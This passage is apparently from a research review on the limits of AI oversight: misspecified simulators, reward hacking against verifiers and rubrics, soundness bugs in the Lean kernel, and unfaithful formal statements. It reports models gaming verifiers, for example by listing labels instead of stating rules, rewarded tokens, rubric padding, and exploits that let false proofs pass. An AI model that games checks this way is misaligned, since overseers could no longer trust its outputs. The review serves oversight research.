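SPIN helped most where the simulator was badly wrong, and did not help with the epidemic, where the simulator was nearly right. Its uncertainty estimates remained poor. In the wind tunnel, SPIN raised the average log probability density at the true hatch angle from −43.0 to −10.0. If the density is per degree, an overseer who ignored the instrument and spread probability evenly over the hatch's 45-degree range would score higher, at −3.8.

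SPIN relies on the translated observations keeping the right connection to the latent value, and this can't be checked with unlabelled data. Suppose half of all machines are faulty, and a simulated sensor reads 1 for faulty machines and 0 for healthy ones. If someone wired the real sensors backwards, real and simulated readings would still be half ones and half zeros. Translators that left the readings unchanged would score perfectly in training, but every answer about a real machine would be wrong.

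### Learning a model of the error

Another use for unlabelled observations is to estimate how the real process distorts the simulator's output. The method in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* goes as follows:

1. Train one network to imitate the simulator's likelihood and another to give the posterior, using 100,000 synthetic pairs.
2. Assume that each real observation is a simulated one plus extra noise, whose size and shape are unknown and may depend on the latent value.
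3. Adjust the noise and the posterior together until the combined model makes 10,000 unlabelled real observations as probable as possible.
4. Fix the noise, add it to new simulated observations, and finish training the posterior on those.

The researchers tested this on four problems with known answers. The score in the table is zero when a posterior's intervals contain the true value as often as they should, and negative when the intervals are too narrow.

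| Problem | What the simulator gets wrong | Ordinary training | With learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour growth | Real tumours have dead cells missing | −0.44 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic | Some weekend cases appear on Monday | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum | Noise is 20%, not 5% | −0.45 | 0.19 |
| Starlight | The stars come from an unusual group | −0.29 | 0.01 |

The severe overconfidence disappeared in all four cases, though the pendulum's intervals became too wide. Matching summaries, by contrast, left the overconfidence almost unchanged. The method needs plenty of real observations and gave poor intervals when it had very few.

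It also needs the noise to have roughly the right form. The version the researchers tested adds noise centred on zero, so it can't represent a gauge that always reads too high, although they suggest adding an offset. A more flexible error model is not always safer. Suppose the overseer fixes the share of faulty machines at 1% and lets the error model turn some silences into alarms. In the factory with too many alarms, the repaired network will count the excess as false alarms and put the chance of a fault after an alarm at 8%, even if the real cause is more faulty machines and the right answer is 57%.

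The method also assumes that the distortion does not change what the latent quantity means. Suppose "faulty" in the simulator means losing pressure, but the real alarms have started responding to harmless hairline cracks. The repaired network will still fit the alarms, but the fault probability it reports will be an estimate of the probability of cracks.

### Correcting the answers with a few labelled cases

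Labelled cases can expose all of these mistakes. If the overseer opens 100 machines whose alarms have sounded and finds 8 faulty ones, the chance of a fault after an alarm is probably between 4% and 15%, whatever the forward model predicted. The overseer no longer needs the forward model to estimate this chance. A simulator is still useful when observations, such as an hour of vibration recordings, are too complicated for the overseer to learn what they indicate from 100 examples.

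Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, combine the two sources:

1. Train a network on synthetic pairs in the usual way.
2. For each labelled real case, run the simulator with the known latent value, to get a simulated counterpart of the real observation.
3. Train a second network to turn real observations into their simulated counterparts, and give the results to the first network.
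4. Train a third network to move the first network's answers towards the known latent values.

The second and third networks train together, so the third learns to make up for the second's mistakes. Ruhlmann and colleagues tested the method with 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 labelled cases, on two artificial problems and on real data from the same kinds of wind and light tunnel. It generally beat three alternatives, and on the tunnels its advantage was greatest with few labelled cases. A network trained only on the labelled cases failed on the light tunnel even with 1,000 of them, so the imperfect simulator helped.

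An earlier method, RoPE, assumes that the real observation gives no further information about the latent quantity once its simulated counterpart is known. This assumption fails if the simulator leaves out something the overseer wants to infer. Ruhlmann and colleagues drop it, but the labelled cases still have to be typical of the rest. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 10%, and engineers open only machines due for repair, half of which are faulty. Nine in ten alarms among those machines will be genuine. A correction based on them would also put the chance of a fault after an alarm at 90% for ordinary machines, when it is actually 8%.

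A small labelled set is also a weak check on the repair. Ruhlmann and colleagues note that the usual calibration test may not be sensitive with only a few labelled cases.

### Aiming for the best fit instead of the truth

Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, accept that the model is wrong and change the question. Their target is the latent value whose simulated observations are closest to the real ones:

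θ* = the value of θ that minimises d(p_θ, p)

Here p_θ is the simulator's distribution of observations, p is the real one, and d is a measure of the difference between them. If the model is correct, θ* is the true value. If not, it is still well defined, and Tomaselli and colleagues show how to give a valid interval for it:

1. Split the real observations into two halves.
2. Use the first half to find a value that fits well.
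3. For each candidate value, use the second half to test whether it fits worse than the value from step 2.
4. Keep every candidate that does not fit significantly worse.

By definition, nothing fits better than θ*, so the test rejects it only by chance. This needs no labels and very few assumptions about the model.

In one experiment, Tomaselli and colleagues fitted a bell curve to data that did not follow one. Over 50 repetitions, their 95% intervals, based on a measure called the Hellinger discrepancy, contained the target 98% of the time. Conventional intervals were about a sixth as wide and contained it 16% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because conventional intervals are designed to capture the value that fits best by a different measure. But the best-fitting value therefore depends on the measure, so the overseer has to choose which kind of fit matters.

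An overseer usually doesn't want to know the best-fitting value. If a feather takes 2 seconds to fall 2 metres, the best-fitting strength of gravity in the formula without air resistance is 1 metre per second squared, about a tenth of the true value. More drops would give a narrower interval around 1, still valid for the best-fitting value. Ruhlmann and colleagues also object that the best-fitting value is generally not useful when the latent quantity has a real-world meaning.

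The best fit is more useful for predicting further observations of the same kind. In *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification*, Zaballa and Hui (2026) used a best fit to adapt a network to 940 measurements of cell signalling whose true parameters nobody knew. The adapted network predicted the measurements better, and its posterior moved towards the best fit. Zaballa and Hui don't treat the best fit as the truth, so the result doesn't show whether the posterior became more accurate.

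Tomaselli and colleagues also suggest adding adjustable terms to the wrong model until it fits. In their example, this method recovers the true value well, but they chose extra terms almost identical to the ones that generated the data.

### Testing whether synthetic data help

An overseer with some labelled cases can at least check whether a synthetic dataset does more good than harm. In *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare a model trained on real data alone with one trained on both real and synthetic data. For each new real case, they subtract the second model's error from the first's. If the synthetic data make no difference, positive and negative results should be equally likely.

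Their test therefore flips the signs of the results at random and checks whether the average improvement falls. Each flip is like a bet against the claim that the synthetic data are useless. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, and the test stops if this grows to 10. If the claim were true, that would happen at most 10% of the time. If a batch of real cases is going badly, the test discards it and draws a larger one. In one example with useful synthetic data, the test stopped after 680 real cases. A more direct test of the average improvement needed about 1,410, and two tests with a fixed sample size used all 2,000.

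The faster test makes two strong assumptions: that synthetic data never make the model worse on average, and that useless data help and harm symmetrically. Rare disasters violate both assumptions. Suppose the synthetic data raise a model's score by 1 point on 999 cases in 1,000 and lower it by 2,000 points on the remaining case. The data do harm on average. But a first batch of 200 cases has an 82% chance of containing no disaster, and an overseer using the test would then conclude that the data are useful. The direct test is safer here because it accounts for the largest possible error, though the overseer has to know the size of that error in advance.

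### Where the labelled cases would come from

The strongest remedies depend on ground truth, and overseers turned to a forward model because they didn't have any. A factory can get ground truth by opening a few machines, and a laboratory can get it by setting the angle of a hatch, but nobody has a comparable way to find out whether a new AI system is scheming.

Ground truth may still be available for some cases, and even a few can help. Ruhlmann and colleagues got useful corrections from as few as 10 to 50 cases, far fewer than training a model from scratch would take. But people can mostly label only the cases they can already judge, and the forward model may go wrong differently on the rest. Suppose engineers can open small machines, whose false-alarm rate is still 5%, but not large ones, whose rate has risen to 10%. If 1% of each are faulty, engineers who open the small machines will confirm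 that an alarm means a 15% chance of a fault. They can't learn from those machines that the chance is only 8% for large ones, however many they open.

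## What changes when training optimises against a verifier?

Training an AI model against a verifier changes the model's answers, which can change the verifier's error rate. Training rewards a wrong answer that passes as much as a right one, so a verifier that made few mistakes before training may make many later. The harm depends mostly on whether the model can find a verifier error to exploit repeatedly. In experiments from 2026, some errors that were rare at the start ruined a model, while much more frequent ones barely mattered.

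### How the training works

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* is a standard way to train language models to reason about mathematics and code. Gupta and Joshi describe the usual version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek popularised with its R1 model:

1. Give the model a problem and have it write several answers, say eight.
2. Run the verifier on each answer. An accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0.
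3. Compare each reward with the average for the group: advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. Adjust the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with new problems and the adjusted model.

If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the average reward is 0.25. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If all eight get the same verdict, the model learns nothing from that problem. The method saves work because nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy.

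### The model chooses what the verifier measures

When training optimises against a verifier, the model in training writes the answers, so it influences the latent quantity, which is whether an answer is right. It has no influence on a simulator's latent values or observations. The share of the model's answers that are right acts as the prior, which shifts with every update. The false-acceptance rate also shifts, because it is an average over the wrong answers the model currently writes.

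Suppose a factory builds each new batch of machines by copying the ones whose alarms stayed silent. At first, 10% of machines are healthy, 89% have an ordinary fault, and 1% have a fault that also cuts the alarm's wire. The alarm stays silent on 95% of healthy machines, 10% of those with an ordinary fault, and all of those with a cut wire. After four rounds of copying, 89% of machines are healthy. But machines with cut wires are copied slightly more often than healthy ones, so their share keeps growing. They make up half the machines after 45 rounds and 94% after 100. The share of silent alarms rises the whole time, so someone who looked only at the alarms would think the machines were still improving.

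### The same verifier on easy and hard tasks

Even before any training, how much an overseer can trust an accepted answer depends on the task's difficulty. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer. If 30% of a model's answers are right and another 1% are wrong but accepted, then 97% of the accepted answers are right. If only 0.1% of answers are right on a harder task, and 1% are still wrong but accepted, then only 9% of the accepted answers are right.

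*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of models exploiting a verifier, using logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier checks only that the output gives every train the right label, so a model can also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

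Helff and colleagues tested for this by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same output again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. They ran 250 puzzles at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows the results for GPT-5 nano, a small model. The last two columns, calculated from their counts, show how often an accepted output was a real rule.

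| Difficulty | GPT-5 nano found a rule | GPT-5 nano listed labels | Accepted outputs that were real rules, GPT-5 nano | Same share for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Easy | 74% | 15% | 83% | 100% |
| Medium | 12% | 59% | 17% | 98% |
| Hard | 3% | 74% | 4% | 99% |

An overseer could trust this verifier with GPT-5 on every level, and with GPT-5 nano only on the easier ones.

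Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcut to training against verifiers. None of the eight models they classed as trained without a verifier took the shortcut, although they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The open model OLMo-3 32B, which was trained with a verifier, never took it either, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, did so 13 times. More reasoning also made the shortcut more common. GPT-5 mini took it on no puzzles at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and over 80 at high.

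A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one against the original verifier and one against a verifier that renamed the objects first. With the original verifier, the model's reward and its score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming verifier, almost no gap appeared. So fixing the verifier removed this shortcut, but someone had to know about it to design the fix.

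### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

A low share of right answers among the accepted ones doesn't always ruin training. If the verifier's errors are random, a right answer still earns more on average than a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi give the difference as

J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

A verifier with the fault alarm's error rates has a J of 0.85. In the hard case above, J is about 0.99, because a right answer always earns the reward and a wrong one earns it about 1% of the time. Training therefore still favours right answers, even though most accepted answers are wrong. It may take a long time, because the model writes about a thousand answers for each right one.

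In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random verifier errors with *systematic* ones, which depend on something in the answer. They trained two models to add several decimal numbers, a task where a program can always compute the right answer, and deliberately introduced errors into the verifier. The table shows how often each trained model got a new sum right on a single try. Before training, the models scored about 21% and 16% under the sampling settings used in training.

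| What the verifier gets wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
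| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic rejections did little damage, because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. Systematic acceptances did much more harm, and how much depended on what else changed along with the rewarded word. Models that learned to write "Certainly" mostly put it in front of ordinary working, while those that learned to write "python" produced something like a program, followed by made-up output.

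Egashira and colleagues measure a pattern's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing the pattern would get from a perfect verifier. It is negative if those answers tend to be worse than the rest. The effect of rewarding a pattern also depends on how common it is at the start. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. The first appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's initial answers, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to 2%. The second appeared in 5.9%, and the model stopped using it, reaching 89% accuracy.

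The verifier's overall error rate would not have predicted these results. When the researchers had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first, but the trained models did worse than when it accepted near misses on both sides. Using a perfect verifier on one training step in ten mostly offset the damage from the "Certainly" error, but preventing the "python" collapse took one step in two. The experiment used short sums with planted errors, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

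### Errors in the verifiers people already use

Xin's audit applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 mathematical answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four programs that check such answers. Most errors were seemingly harmless rejections of correct answers. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures of one widely used checker in its default configuration. Judging by the results on sums, a model could learn to leave out a final full stop, so these rejections would mainly slow training down.

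One checker looked best on rewritten right answers, judging all of them correctly except the 12.7% on which it gave no verdict. It was also the one that accepted every off-by-one answer when the right answer was 10,000 or more, though it accepted none below 10,000. Its 16% average across all the off-by-one answers doesn't show this split. Xin did no training, but Egashira and colleagues used the same tolerance, one part in ten thousand, to train a model that already followed instructions. Performance stalled below the level reached with a perfect verifier, and it collapsed at every larger tolerance they tried. Sums with several decimal places give a model many ways to be nearly right, so the effect on ordinary maths problems might be smaller.

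False acceptances are also common in tests for code. *KernelAudit* (2026) examines programs that check AI-written code for graphics chips. Of the 148 wrong programs in one collection, the strictest checker accepted 23 and the most lenient accepted 136.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether naturally occurring errors like these damage a model, and fixed the main comparison and success criteria in advance. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short programming tasks in two versions, one using the tasks' original tests (about three per task) and the other using a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each version ran five times for 400 steps.

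The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the larger test sets, but the models trained on them were hardly any worse. On new tasks they scored 0.20 points lower than the models trained on the larger test sets, and Zhang's upper bound on the true difference was 0.75 points. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test sets and found that about 48% were really wrong, so the difference wasn't small because the extra reward went to good programs. Most of the others failed because of problems such as faulty extra tests, so the larger test sets weren't ground truth either.

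The wrong programs also didn't become more common during training. The untrained model was already writing programs with the same mistakes, and these programs passed the tests. The task with the most wrong programs had 55, all different. This may explain why the outcome was so much milder than with the train puzzles. Listing names works on every puzzle, whereas a gap in one task's tests helps only with that task. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude in their survey that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

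Zhang's result covers small models and fairly short training. Two other small models trained for 800 steps also showed no increase in wrong programs, though for one of them the test would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points. Larger models might find tricks that these did not.

The most useful part of the study for an overseer may be a low-compute check that Zhang ran before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. On tasks where this happened, 46% of the programs rewarded during training failed the larger set, compared with 2% on the other tasks.

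Such a check can go out of date as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A verifier's accuracy may also differ between subjects. In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a specialised verifier was right on 96% of chemistry answers but 89% of biology answers, even when given the reference answer.

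### Rubrics for tasks without exact checks

Most questions in medicine or science have no short answer that a program can check against an answer key, so developers often replace the key with a *rubric*, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. A language model judges which items an answer satisfies, and the reward is the weight of those items divided by the total weight. The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave something out.

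In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the rubric items for which the model had newly gained credit all three graders rejected.

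| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's reward kept rising after the answers had stopped improving. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

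The stronger judge didn't solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. After medical training with that judge, the three graders preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual accuracy and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving things out. The model got more credit by writing longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

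All the graders in this study were language models, so they may share blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setup only once. But weak graders can't easily explain the conflict between the two sets of preferences, since the same three models produced both.

They also found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood closely followed the score from the three graders and peaked at about the same time, so an overseer could use it to decide when to stop training. It can't detect what the rubric leaves out, though, because the comparison depends on the same rubric.

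### Do skills carry over to tasks nobody can check?

Developers might hope to avoid these problems by training only on tasks with reliable checks and relying on the skills to carry over to other tasks. There is some evidence that they do. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of one base model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies got their reward from an answer checker and others from a *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences that scores a whole response. The last two columns of the table show results on tests of open-ended conversation, as judged by another language model.

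| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, answer checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on maths with a checker greatly improved the model's performance at code and conversation, although the training included neither. Part of the gain in conversation may come from starting with a base model, which has had no training as an assistant and may simply be learning to answer the question.

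One objection to training against a verifier is that its reward contains no information about anything it doesn't check. Suppose a model writes reports on experiments, and a program can check the figures but not the interpretation. Two reports with the same correct figures get the same reward, even if one of them greatly overstates what the experiment showed. Training can still change the interpretations, but only as a side effect. Suppose half the reports are careful, and the figures are right in 60% of the careful reports and 40% of the careless ones. Then 60% of the reports with correct figures are careful, so training makes careful reports more common. If the careless reports had correct figures more often, training would make them more common instead. Once the figures are always right, the reward no longer favours either kind.

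This would explain why the gains in conversation level off. The models trained with an answer checker scored at most 35.1 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 61.2 for the one trained on conversation. Yin and colleagues also tested an existing model that had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, but it scored only 30.3. Using the reward model on maths problems gave 34.3, so the reward model alone wasn't enough. The largest gains came from training on conversation itself, with a reward that depended on the whole response.

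Side effects can also be harmful, as the loss of factual accuracy in the rubric study suggests. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that training a vision-language model only on reasoning rewards lowered its performance on a perception test by 7%. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) reports that, even with the same verifier and model, the benefit of training can depend on the task. On one set of visual maths problems, training raised accuracy on new questions from 65% to 73%. On a broader test, accuracy rose by 3.8 points on the training questions but fell by 0.8 points on new ones.

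Training may transfer a general approach to new subjects more than the ability to execute it. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) trained models on artificial puzzles and tested them on maths. A preference for working with a problem's structure transferred to maths, but the paper concludes that models still need practice in a subject to execute the steps well.

Checking a model's reasoning as well as its answers during training seems to help its skills carry over to harder problems. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), about 34% of solutions with the right final answer failed at least one check of their arithmetic, logic or use of the problem's constraints. The researchers trained models on their own solutions to school-level problems and tested them on harder ones. After five rounds, a model trained on every solution with a right answer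 improved from 45.5% to 46.2%, while one trained only on solutions whose reasoning also passed reached 51.2%.

All these measurements come from tasks that somebody could grade. An overseer can imitate a task that nobody can grade by withholding a grading method during training and using it only afterwards, as Yin and colleagues in effect did with code. The result is most informative when the test task resembles the one nobody can grade, so good performance on short programs is weak evidence of whether a model would interpret an honesty experiment fairly.

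## What do formal specifications and proof checkers leave unchecked?

A proof checker, the strictest verifier an overseer can use, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so it rejects arguments that are persuasive but wrong. But people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended and that its assumptions hold in the real world. AI systems can now write proofs millions of lines long, so these two checks are becoming the hard part of verification. They are also the main difficulty for *guaranteed safe AI*, a proposal to prove that AI systems are safe.

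### Soundness, faithful statements and assumptions

Suppose a factory's program should list every machine that is losing too much pressure, in order of machine number. Even after a checker accepts a proof that the program works, the proof could mislead the factory.

The proof checker itself might be wrong. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Suppose a checker lets people cancel a common factor from both sides of an equation without checking that the factor isn't zero. Someone could then derive 1 = 2 from 1 × 0 = 2 × 0. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the checker would accept a proof that a broken program works.

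The formal statement also might not be *faithful*, meaning it doesn't express what its readers think it does. If it requires only that the machine numbers come out in increasing order, a program that prints no numbers satisfies it.

The proof might also depend on a false assumption. Suppose it assumes pressure readings are in kilopascals, and engineers fit a new sensor that reports in bars. One bar is 100 kilopascals, so a serious loss of 200 kilopascals reaches the program as the number 2, and the program leaves that machine off the list.

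A second, sound checker would reject the proof that cancels a zero. It would accept the other two, because their logic is fine.

### Statements that don't mean what they seem to

The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would at least come to light, because nobody could prove the false version.

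A formal statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that is too hard, because its proof succeeds. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built one from Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The statement tests whether two primes add up to a target by checking that their sum minus the target is 0. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0, and the primes 3 and 3 pass for every even target from 6 upwards. Six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true, but 3 and 3 add up to only one of the 999,998 targets that Karazoupis checked.

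Similar faults occur by accident in the benchmarks that researchers use to compare AI provers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports 4,833 findings from automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. Most findings were only warnings, for example that a formula might divide by zero, which Lean allows and evaluates as zero. For 398 findings, the checker certified that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample.

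These figures don't give an error rate, because many problems appear in several versions. More than half of the certified faults (208) came from one benchmark, ProverBench. In most of those, the file had Lean accept a statement without proof, and a model could then cite that statement instead of proving anything.

The audit also found faults that need a human reader. Some came from translating problems into Lean:

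- One statement left out the condition that a space is finite-dimensional.
- Another kept an inequality but dropped the question of when its two sides are equal.
- A third had assumptions that contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed.

Other faults were in the original problem. ProverBench gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x, because its source had swapped x and u. This formula misses the solution x = 0, y = 1, which has u = 1, since √3 is not a power of 2 + √3. Benchmarks also go out of date as Lean and its library change, and people who update them can alter a problem's meaning without recording the change.

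These faults can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 problems with certified faults that made them unprovable. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals but solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. Statements that were too weak had inflated scores in the benchmark ProofNet, and the provers' scores fell when researchers repaired them. The two effects can partly cancel, so a believable overall score is not evidence that the problems are sound.

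Certified faults alone would change most scores only slightly. In the largest benchmark, FormalMath, they affect at most 2.5% of the problems. Nobody knows how many subtler mistranslations remain, and finding them takes expert reading. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried using language models instead. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Newer models may do better.

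Formal statements are also getting harder to read as the theorems get more advanced. Xena describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI system proved it, since many mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false. But the proof wouldn't reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

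Sometimes a formal statement is correct but isn't the result people associate with it. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

A machine-checked proof can also differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't follow the written argument. If a theorem is stated faithfully in Lean, the Lean proof is enough to establish it. But the mismatch matters if an overseer wants to use Lean to grade an AI system's explanation, because the system could prove the theorem one way and explain it another.

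### Bugs in the checkers

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof was invalid and passed only because of a bug in Lean's *kernel*, the small core program that checks every proof.

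A week later, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel skipped a check on part of certain definitions, so an invalid expression placed there could lead to a contradiction. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan cut the disproof down to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour and released it the same day. They later tightened the kernel's rules for these definitions and added tests based on the exploit.

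Independent checkers reduce this risk because a false proof has to get past all of them. Nanoda, a checker that another programmer wrote separately in a different language, made the check that Lean's kernel skipped. The false disproof still passed a week-old version of nanoda because that version had an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed. The disproof hid, in the one place Lean's kernel didn't check, an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two different bugs, but only if people keep every checker up to date.

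The checkers also have to be independent. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design. Independence helps most against accidents. If two checkers each accept one false proof in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, only one false proof in a million will pass both. Someone who deliberately searches for a false proof that passes both can do much better than chance.

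Other bugs turned up that summer. Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that a researcher had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, Lean (2026) fixed several more, some of which OpenAI's internal models had helped find. Nanoda rejected the exploits for one of these bugs but accepted a false proof based on another. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a fault in how Lean handles text, outside the kernel, to make a nonsensical proof appear to pass.

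Checker bugs are more common than they once seemed. Most of those described here required input built to exploit them, so an honest mathematician would be very unlikely to trigger one by accident. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted is more likely to trigger one, because training rewards whatever passes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an older bug, outside the kernel, that let Lean report success without properly checking a proof. At least three proofs credited to the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it.

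Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with four besides the official one. Anthropic's model Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved it consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's own code, as long as the set theory behind the proof is consistent and the official checker checked the proof correctly. The compiler and other software that con-leche runs on could still have bugs, so the developers also translated con-leche into another language and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Con-leche can check Lean's whole mathematics library in about 100 seconds on eight processor cores, so running several checkers need not take much computing time.

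These measures may still let a false proof through. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an online post, describes a bet that within a year a false "proof" will survive both AI and human scrutiny. The Collatz disproof doesn't count towards the bet because its reviewers could tell that it relied on a cheat.

### What the proofs take for granted

Even if the proof checker is sound and the formal statement captures what was intended, the proof's assumptions remain unchecked. For example, ten AI agents wrote a compression library, lean-zip, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under 1 gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that an AI agent tested the library with automatically generated inputs and, in more than 105 million runs, found no memory errors in the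 verified code but two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in the Lean runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes of data, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. For an enormous n, the sum exceeded the largest number the computer could represent and wrapped around to a small one, as a car's odometer does. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and let the program write far more. The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct, so they couldn't reveal the bug.

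The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which the agents had never verified. A 156-byte file could list an enormous size for its contents, and the program would crash trying to allocate that much memory. Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which covers only data that lean-zip has compressed. The theorem also doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input, so a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it.

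The same pattern appeared in 2011, when researchers tested CompCert, a verified C compiler, and found no bugs in its verified optimisation steps but some in the unverified part that first reads the code. Specifications can also be wrong, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite studies of industrial projects in which faulty specifications accounted for a substantial share of the problems that came up during proof attempts.

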